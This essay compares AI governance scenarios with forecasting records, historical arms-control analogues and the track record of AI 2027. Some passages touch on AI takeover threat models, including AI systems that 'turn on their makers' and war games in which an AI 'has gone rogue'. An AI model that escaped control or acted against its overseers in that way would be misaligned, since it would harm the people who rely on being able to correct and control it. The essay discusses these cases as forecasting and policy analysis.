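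Splitting a scenario into steps resolves much of the dispute. Gunitsky's objection is strong when applied to what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has observed one, but governments have often had to decide whether to let each other's inspectors in, so the objection is weak for that step. There are also precedents for how governments respond to threats to humanity. Gunitsky himself recommends the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied how great powers had responded to earlier threats, such as nuclear and biological weapons.

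AI might change the governments too, for instance by advising them or by suddenly making one side much stronger. That is a good reason to adjust the base rate more for events late in a story, after takeoff has begun, but it matters less for a deal that has to come before takeoff.

### How forecasting panels have done

Panels of forecasters can combine base rates with judgement. The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The gap barely narrowed over months of argument. Many of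 those with low estimates relied on base rates, including the long record of failed predictions of doom.

Participants in the tournament also made forecasts about the near future, and FRI checked those in 2025. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

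This was a bad miss by people who are usually good at forecasting, most likely because they expected AI to improve at about its earlier pace. FRI found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected, so the miss doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction. The misses also concern AI capabilities rather than government decisions, so they give more reason to distrust base rates for the pace of a takeoff than for the signing of a treaty.

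A later FRI panel made a similar mistake. Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests that FRI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

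FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly surveys more than 300 specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Unlike a single survey, this shows whether people revise their forecasts as AI improves. Many of the questions are about what will have happened by 2030 or 2040. Before those dates, such a question can be settled only if the event happens early, so a tally of the questions settled so far would make the panel look too cautious even if its forecasts were sound. The Olympiad question didn't have this flaw, because its deadline was the end of 2025 and it could be settled as either yes or no.

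## Testing a scenario against historical analogues

A historical analogue is a single past case that someone compares in detail with the case they are judging, whereas a base rate counts each treaty as one success or failure and ignores how it came about. People arguing about AI often use nuclear weapons as the analogue, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from them. People can easily pick an analogue to fit a conclusion they have already reached. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on nuclear agreements, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants a deal with China, cites the alliance that defeated Hitler.

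Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure that makes the choice less arbitrary:

1. Describe the situation and list the ways it could end.
2. Ask each expert to write down as many similar past cases as they can.
3. Have the expert rate how similar each case is and say which of the listed endings it matches.
4. Have somebody else turn the answers into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the ending of the case the expert rated most similar.

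They tested structured analogies on the eight conflicts that Green also used to test role play. Experts using their own judgement chose the right ending 32 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for guessing. With structured analogies, they were right 46 percent of the time. Experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, about as often as Green's role players. Letting experts work together did not help. An INFORMS press release, *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, reports that error fell 39 percent for experts who could think of at least two cases. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be associated with having a second case, though people who can name two may simply know more.

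For AI forecasts, the 60 percent accuracy rate is mostly out of reach. A few former weapons inspectors have direct experience of something similar, but nobody has negotiated a limit on superintelligence. The 46 percent rate is a better guide, and it means the method is wrong more often than right. The method is still useful for showing which past case a forecast depends on.

Suppose the United States and China try to agree on a verified slowdown of AI. They might fail to agree, limit only what outsiders can see, sign a ban that one side secretly breaks, or sign an inspected limit that lasts.

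### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for international control of atomic energy. The group assumed that inspections would not be enough. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run everything that could lead to a bomb, while countries kept licensed power plants. The authority would spread its own plants among countries so that no country gained an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. *AI 2040* places some data centres in third countries for a similar reason.

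President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress would accept him. Under Baruch's changes, described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union instead proposed that countries destroy their bombs first, within three months, and that each punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The commission dissolved in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957, as *You need to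 know about the Baruch Plan* recounts.

The difficulty of monitoring compliance helped defeat the plan before any monitoring began. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have told the US government enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet government's survival. They think the plan would have failed for several other reasons too. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and American officials wanted theirs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. By mid-1946, the American side had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

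American officials also overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. A government that expects to stay ahead for a decade has little reason to bargain its lead away. American officials who think Chinese AI is years behind could make the same mistake.

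Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading much into the result, because this is one case and a single shock could have changed it. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore study how officials behaved along the way, whereas structured analogies use only the outcome. More hopefully, they find that a proposal that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of the bomb's first use. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss Plan A as unthinkable. But much of the support for international control was shallow and faded within months, so a government's endorsement of such a plan would be weak evidence that a deal was coming.

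### Limits on what others could see

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers, the most important weapons of their day. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their fleets of these ships, with the first three in the ratio 5:5:3, and to stop building new ones for a time. Most of them already had more than the caps allowed, so they scrapped large numbers of ships, according to a U.S. Navy history.

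Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed what governments had already decided. Britain was budgeting as if there would be no great war for ten years, and Congress wanted to save money. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that his country couldn't afford the fleet he had planned. His navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 because it knew it would lose a shipbuilding race. Katō reasoned that the ratio would limit a much richer rival. *AI 2040* expects China to reason in much the same way.

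The treaty had no inspectors, but governments told one another when they began a new battleship and how big it was, and a ship that took years to build was hard to hide. That worked well enough for battleships. But the treaty capped the size of cruisers and not their number, so governments competed in cruisers instead. Costlow notes that Japan came to lead the world in heavy cruisers, some of which also exceeded the size limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Costlow thinks the treaty also did harm by making Britain and the United States slow to rearm in the 1930s. That is plausible, though the Depression and the public's fear of another war would have slowed them anyway.

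In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, but the Soviet government feared they would spy.

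A calculation with invented numbers shows what the four extra visits were worth. Suppose seismographs record 70 suspicious tremors a year, of which five are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and recognise any test they visit. With three inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is

1 − (65/70 × 64/69 × 63/68) = 20 percent.

With seven inspections it is 42 percent. More visits help, but we can't tell from the arithmetic whether 42 percent is enough. Daley makes the same point about the real negotiations, in which both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

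The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but not underground tests. It is still in force. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and nearly all the later tests were underground.

Daley applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Outsiders can see data centres and their power supplies, and chips could record how their owners use them. But better tools for analysing those records would also reveal more of each side's secrets, so better detection could make governments less willing to allow monitoring. The seismologists of 1963 had an easier problem because a better seismograph reveals little about a bomb's design.

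### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than either of these agreements, because it banned a whole class of weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969, partly because its military doubted their value. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

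The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention is still in force but has no inspectors, because talks on adding them collapsed in 2001.

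The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying case for an AI deal, because a laboratory making a weapon can look much like one making a vaccine, and a data centre training a dangerous system could likewise look like one doing permitted work. But the programme survived under a treaty with no verification, so it shows what happens when nobody checks and is weak evidence about whether checking would have worked. Plan A assumes that somebody will try to cheat and relies on tracking chips, which a cheat would need in large numbers.

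### Restraint without a treaty

People sometimes leave a valuable technology alone without any agreement between governments. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that this is common and lists examples, including human cloning, geoengineering, and the early genetic engineering experiments that researchers paused on their own initiative. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines the geoengineering case in detail.

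Spraying fine particles into the stratosphere would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but no country does it. Until 2006 scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo, the number passed 50 a year by 2009. But most climate scientists remained opposed, funding was scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against outdoor experiments. Researchers attempted two such experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Governments therefore lack the evidence of safety they would want before starting. No inspectors enforce this restraint, though spraying on a useful scale would be hard to hide.

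The restraint on geoengineering may not last. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that the technology is increasingly presented as an emergency remedy, now that the world is overshooting its climate goals.

It is also unclear how strong the temptation to pursue geoengineering was. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, because most of the benefit would go to everyone else. Its follow-up post, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. The taboo on geoengineering also worked while the field was tiny, whereas thousands of people have built careers in AI. And a norm that most people follow may not be enough if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe.

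AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and eleven it considers plausible. Because the list includes only cases of restraint, it can show that restraint happens but not how often it fails.

### Kokotajlo's objection to the nuclear analogy

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that nuclear weapons are a poor match for AI because they are "much less dangerous to the power that has them". He thinks a country's own bombs are far less likely to go off by accident than AI systems are to turn on their makers. Whoever controls a superintelligence might also use it to become dictator at home, which a president can't do with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the country in the lead has reasons for restraint that Truman did not have, and the nuclear record makes a deal look less likely than it is.

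Kokotajlo has found a real difference, but this argument works only if leaders believe in the danger. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the accident risks of AI are subtler and can seem fantastic. Grace notes that nobody would be tempted to build a machine they expected to ruin them, so the problem is that developers may be wrong about the danger or willing to gamble.

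His preferred analogue is US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. He expects Plan A to look more like hundreds of officials in constant contact, planning a war together, than like two sides signing a treaty and going home. The two countries had been close to enemies until 1941, and they never fully trusted each other. The Americans sent the Soviets huge quantities of supplies. Both countries agreed to fight Germany until it surrendered, and each could see without inspectors whether the other was fighting.

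The alliance is a good model for daily coordination but a poor one for openness about technology. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb project and start talks on controlling it. They didn't, and Soviet spies found out about the project anyway. Roosevelt and Churchill kept the technology most like AI secret from a country fighting the same enemy, whereas Plan A asks its participants to publish their AI research. The cooperation also faded after the victory in 1945, and the former allies failed to agree on the Baruch Plan in 1946.

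The alliance also formed only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor. Kokotajlo sees a similar pattern in the roughly 100 war games his team has run. In many games, though not most, the players for the United States and China agree to shut AI down, but usually too late, after an AI system has gone rogue.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Can others see the activity? | Civilian value | Danger to the owner | Parties | Result |
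|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI slowdown | Large data centres, yes; the work inside, no | Very high | Possibly extreme, but disputed | Two at first, then all countries with major AI projects or a big role in making chips | Unknown |
| Baruch Plan | Partly; the Soviet Union was closed to outsiders | Uncertain, with high hopes | Low | Twelve, of which two mattered most | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Almost none | Low | Five | Lapsed after 14 years |
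| 1963 test ban | In the air, yes; underground, not always | Little | Low, apart from fallout | Three at first | Partial ban, still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly | High for the underlying research | Moderate, from leaks | Dozens at first, now most countries | Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Geoengineering | Yes, at full scale | High | Moderate, shared with everyone | No agreement; any large country could act | Nobody has done it at scale |
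| Wartime alliance | Yes, on the battlefield | None | Low; the enemy was the danger | Three main allies | Broke up after victory |

No case matches AI on every point. In particular, none of the earlier technologies combined great civilian value with a serious chance of destroying its owner. Biological research is the closest match in its civilian value and in how little of the work outsiders can see. Battleships are a better match in one respect, because they, like large data centres, take years and a great deal of money to build.

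The table also lacks an agreement with inspected limits that lasted. The 1987 INF Treaty was one, lasting three decades, and experts who listed every case they could think of would probably include it. Suppose one expert gave the following invented ratings, which leave out geoengineering and the wartime alliance because neither was a negotiation over limits.

| Case | Similarity, 0 to 10 | Matching result for AI |
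|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 7 | No agreement |
| 1963 test ban | 6 | Limit only on what outsiders can see |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 5 | Ban that one side secretly breaks |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 4 | Limit only on what outsiders can see |
| INF Treaty | 3 | Inspected limit that lasts |

If the rule is to follow the most similar case, the forecast is no agreement. If the rule is to add up the ratings for each result, a limit on what outsiders can see comes first, with 10 of the 25 points, and no agreement gets 7. Now suppose Kokotajlo persuades the expert that the nuclear monopoly of 1946 is a worse match, and the Baruch Plan's rating drops to 5. The first rule now also predicts a limit on what outsiders can see. One small change of opinion has reversed its forecast, while the second rule's forecast has stayed the same. (The points are not probabilities, since they reflect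 which cases the expert happened to remember.)

### What depends on the choice of analogue

Most of the arms control cases suggest that governments accept limits that rivals can check from outside more readily than inspections of secret work. The agreements of 1922 and 1963 covered things rivals could see, and the Baruch Plan failed partly over access. The INF Treaty is the main exception, and Costlow notes that it became possible only after Gorbachev came to power. For AI, this makes a limit on large data centres more likely than full openness about research, which Kokotajlo ranks as the second most important part of Plan A.

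Dodge and Hochberg think that even the first kind of limit would fail. They argue that an inspector would have nothing to count, because the same AI system can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They say that Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) This is a strong objection to banning particular uses, but a weaker one to capping chips, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg also cite chip smuggling and Chinese firms' use of American chips through cloud services. These are real problems, though they arose under export controls that China had never agreed to.

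In these cases, rivals also competed harder in whatever the agreement left out. The naval powers built cruisers, and the nuclear powers tested underground. If a deal limited the size of training runs, companies would probably put more effort into getting better results from small ones. This is a reason to ask what the characters in any AI scenario do with the money and talent that a deal frees up.

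How much secret cheating matters depends on the analogue. A hidden battleship would hardly have changed the naval balance, but a hidden stock of anthrax could kill a great many people. The naval case is the better guide to AI if a dangerous system needs a giant data centre, and the biological case is better if a few thousand chips are enough. Algorithms keep improving, which reduces the computing power needed, so the better guide could change during the life of a single deal.

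The cases differ most in whether the country that was behind signed. Japan accepted an inferior position in 1922, while Stalin refused one in 1946. Both countries were behind the United States, but Katō thought Japan would lose a race and Stalin thought he could catch up. Which analogue fits better therefore depends on whether China's leaders think they can catch up in AI. The scenario in *AI 2040* is plausible only if they doubt it, or if they fear AI more than Stalin feared the bomb. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to favour an agreement because it is behind, but they think it would sign to cheat.

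## How past scenarios compare with what happened

Readers can compare a scenario with historical analogues before any of its events are due, and with what happened once its dates have passed. The oldest stories about governing a dangerous new technology are about atomic energy, and their predictions about the weapon were much more accurate than their predictions about who would control it.

### Three stories about the atom

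H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in early 1914, 31 years before Hiroshima. In the novel, a scientist discovers how to release atomic energy in 1933, industry comes to depend on it, and in 1956 a world war breaks out in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on major cities. Wells had learnt about radioactivity from a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. He saw that one aircraft could destroy a city and that there would be no real defence. Unlike real atomic bombs, his keep erupting for weeks, and they are used eleven years later than the real ones were. In a 1921 preface, he called himself a slow prophet and explained that he had delayed the war partly to give the chemists time to make their discovery.

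His political predictions were much less accurate. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago in Switzerland and hand their powers to a world republic, which takes charge of all atomic material. One king hides some bombs, and the new government catches him. In reality, no country gave up its sovereignty, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" appeared in May 1941, before the United States had entered World War II. In the story, a secret American uranium project produces a radioactive dust, and Germany surrenders after the British drop it on Berlin. The United States then tries to keep the peace by grounding the world's aircraft, fights a four-day war with a Soviet-like rival, and sets up an international patrol to police everyone with the dust. The patrol's commander ends up as dictator of the world. Heinlein was wrong about the dust but right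 that an American project would produce a decisive weapon during the war and that the American monopoly would be short. Some Americans later argued for using the nuclear monopoly to impose a settlement, but no president tried it.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, published "The Voice of the Dolphins" in 1961. In the story, American and Soviet scientists open a joint institute in Vienna and announce that they can talk to dolphins, whose advice leads the world to disarm by the late 1980s. The narrator hints that the scientists may have invented the dolphins' part. Szilard correctly expected that both sides would build missiles that a first strike could not destroy, and that the world would narrowly escape nuclear war several times. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries also opened a joint research institute near Vienna in 1972. But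 the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and a 1987 treaty abolished only one class of missile.

All three authors thought the bomb would force the world to replace rival armed states with something else, whether a republic, a dictatorship or general disarmament. Instead, the rival states kept their bombs and deterred one another. The authors probably predicted the weapon better than the politics because known physics limited what the weapon could be, while the political outcome depended on decisions nobody had made yet. They probably also avoided predicting a forty-year stalemate because it would have made a poor ending for a story.

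These three stories are also a biased sample, because people remember them for what they got right. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, tried to avoid this problem in 2022 by scoring three writers chosen for their fame: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein. It collected several hundred of their predictions, mostly from essays and interviews, marked each right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated how hard it would have been to guess. Among the predictions marked right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke were right roughly 45 percent of the time, while Heinlein, who wrote perhaps the most impressive of the three atomic stories, was right about 25 percent of the time.

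The percentages depend on the grader. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored a different group of futurists that year, thought Arb's grading was too generous. He found that most of the futurists he scored were right less than about a tenth of the time. We can't learn much about stories from either exercise, because novelists don't usually intend their plots as predictions.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo meant his scenario as a set of predictions, at least loosely. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that Collier (2026) went through with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He predicted training runs costing over $100 million, American restrictions on chips for China (which he placed in 2024, two years after they happened), models that improve their answers by working on them for longer,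 and AI assistants in 2026.

His largest error was expecting a flood of AI propaganda to divide the internet until liberals and conservatives were using separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks hidden influence would be hard to detect. He also expected new chip factories too soon. But he underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users when there are now billions.

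### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* has far more numbers to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each of them. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

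| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, perhaps not for the largest training run |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Already substantial in early 2025 | Late 2025 was about where they had put early 2025 |
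| AI agents | Useful to programmers, unreliable, little used as personal assistants | Much the same |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress overall was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They admit that some of these predictions were easy. For example, AI companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the story came out.

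The 65 percent depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Using categories is sensible because the authors are most uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. But the choice changes the result as much as the next several months of evidence did. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised their estimate to about 75 percent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

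In the story, the takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those intervals would stretch to 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought in February that slower growth in computing power and staff would push the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

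A pace below 1 was roughly to be expected. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, described the story as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile, meaning that about four futures in five would be slower. Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual top score was 81 percent. They expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned, while *AI 2027* was much closer.

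#### The measure that matters most to the plot

A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 percent average came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres, and that AI's boost to AI research was, by the authors' own estimate, only 17 percent of what they had predicted. This is a strong objection, because the takeoff in the story happens only if AI speeds up AI research.

The AI Futures Project replied that the mistake was mainly in the starting point. The project published *AI 2027* before METR reported its randomised trial, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. It had therefore set the early boost from AI too high. This explains the error, but the project still misjudged how much AI was helping when it wrote the scenario.

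*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by November 2026 AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. According to the update, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The update concludes that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74).

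A rough check gives the same direction. In the story, AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and its authors attribute about half of all AI progress to algorithms. Overall progress would then be about 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9, or 1.45 times as fast, which is less than 1.7. This measure is five months ahead after 19 months, so it has moved about a quarter faster than in the story.

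The November estimate covers one measure at one company, so it doesn't overturn the earlier grades, which covered many measures. It is also uncertain, since applying the same 80 percent to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4 times. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the most important criticism of the February grade no longer holds.

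It also shows that the forecasters can be wrong in either direction. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November.

### The dispute over the timeline model

Alongside the story, the AI Futures Project published a forecast of when AI would surpass human programmers. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the forecast. The model used METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled after 4.5 months. In one version, which the forecasters weighted at about 40 percent, each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

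Under that rule, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029. Titotal objected that this happens wherever the curve starts. The table applies the formula to the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman programmer, 1.5 months and 10 years of human work, and then to an absurdly low starting point. The table omits the model's additional speed-up from AI-assisted research.

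| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings | Time at a steady 4.5 months each | Time if each is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

An AI system that started out able to manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be sixty billion times worse, yet it would reach the threshold only 16 months later. Titotal also complained that the forecasters had treated the 10 percent as certain, although it mattered more than almost anything else in the model. Another complaint was that their arguments for accelerating growth didn't support this particular curve.

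Lifland accepted some of these points, dropped one of the arguments and allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that their changes had pushed the forecast's median back by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. They said the model had taken about 5 percent as much effort as the story and had served mostly as a check on it. Kokotajlo had based his original median on other arguments and a cruder model, and the group said they would have rewritten the story if the final model had made 2027 implausible.

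This is a good defence of the story but not of the model. If the date came from Kokotajlo's judgement, refuting the model doesn't refute the date. But the model's curve gives nearly the same answer for almost any starting point, so it is a weak check on anybody's judgement. Readers who trusted the story because of its graphs had less reason to than they thought.

A second error in the graphs affects the grading. The project's first time-horizon curve did not come from its model, and the project replaced it in December 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that real time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the original. The measurements are the same in both comparisons, but the original curve rose about 1.6 times as fast as the corrected one.

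The 1.04 is a fairer grade for the model, though the forecasters took the corrected curve from the model runs that produce a superhuman programmer in March 2027, as in the story. The 0.66 is a fairer grade for the forecast published in April 2025. A forecaster who could replace a published curve after seeing results would be hard to prove wrong. It is best to report both grades, as the forecasters did.

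### The political predictions

Figures for computing power give little evidence of whether a scenario's writers understood governments. *AI 2027* also includes political events with dates, and FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared several of them with the news in April 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the timeline forecast and had been more sceptical than the other forecasters.

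In the story, the US Department of Defense quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop some limits on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused and expanded its contract.

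FutureSearch sees a parallel with a later passage in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. This seems too generous, because in the story a company removes suspect individuals while working closely with the government, whereas in reality the government tried to punish a company. Someone who knows what happened can match almost any sentence in a long story to a real event. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, is a closer parallel. Officials in the story threaten to use it to pool the country's computing power, and the Pentagon did threaten Anthropic with it, though the aim was to remove the company's restrictions.

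The story was more accurate about secrecy. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public in January 2027, partly because of its dangers. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, to about 40 organisations.

The predictions about China are easier to check because they are more specific. In the story, China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026, and a chip shortage holds its companies back. The real gap has been similar. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, counted several organisations near the frontier in each country in March. By November the gap was at risk of widening to nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes the founder of the Chinese company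 DeepSeek as saying that it "simply can't afford to train the largest models".

But the story's Chinese leader responds to this weakness by starting to nationalise AI research, and over the following year the best researchers merge into one collective. There were some signs of this. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) described state institutions, laboratories and companies working together towards artificial general intelligence. In 2026 a state-backed fund was in talks to lead an investment in DeepSeek, and regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus, according to War on the Rocks.

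Even so, China's AI industry has been spreading out rather than merging. Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology business have started building their own models. Peng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that by October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, a private company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that oversight is growing in both the United States and China, but that neither has total state control.

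| In the story | By late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One American company leads its rivals by 3–9 months (late 2025) | A lead of 0–2 months in early 2026 | Wrong |
| China is about six months behind (mid-2026) | Similar, perhaps growing to nine | About right |
| Beijing starts to nationalise AI research (mid-2026) | More state money and control, but more competing companies | Mostly wrong so far |
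| The Pentagon quietly expands its AI contracts (late 2026) | Contracts from 2025, then a public fight with one supplier | Right about the contracts, wrong about the relationship |
| The leading company withholds its best model (January 2027) | Anthropic did so in April 2026 | Right, nine months early |
| China steals a leading American model (February 2027) | Not yet due | None |

*AI 2027* predicted the pressures on governments better than the arrangements that resulted. Similarly, the atomic stories were roughly right about the danger the weapon would create but wrong about the regime that would follow. In *AI 2027*, a president who controlled OpenBrain would control the American side of the race. Several real American companies are nearly level, so controlling any one of them would not give a president that much control, which matters for the rest of the scenario.

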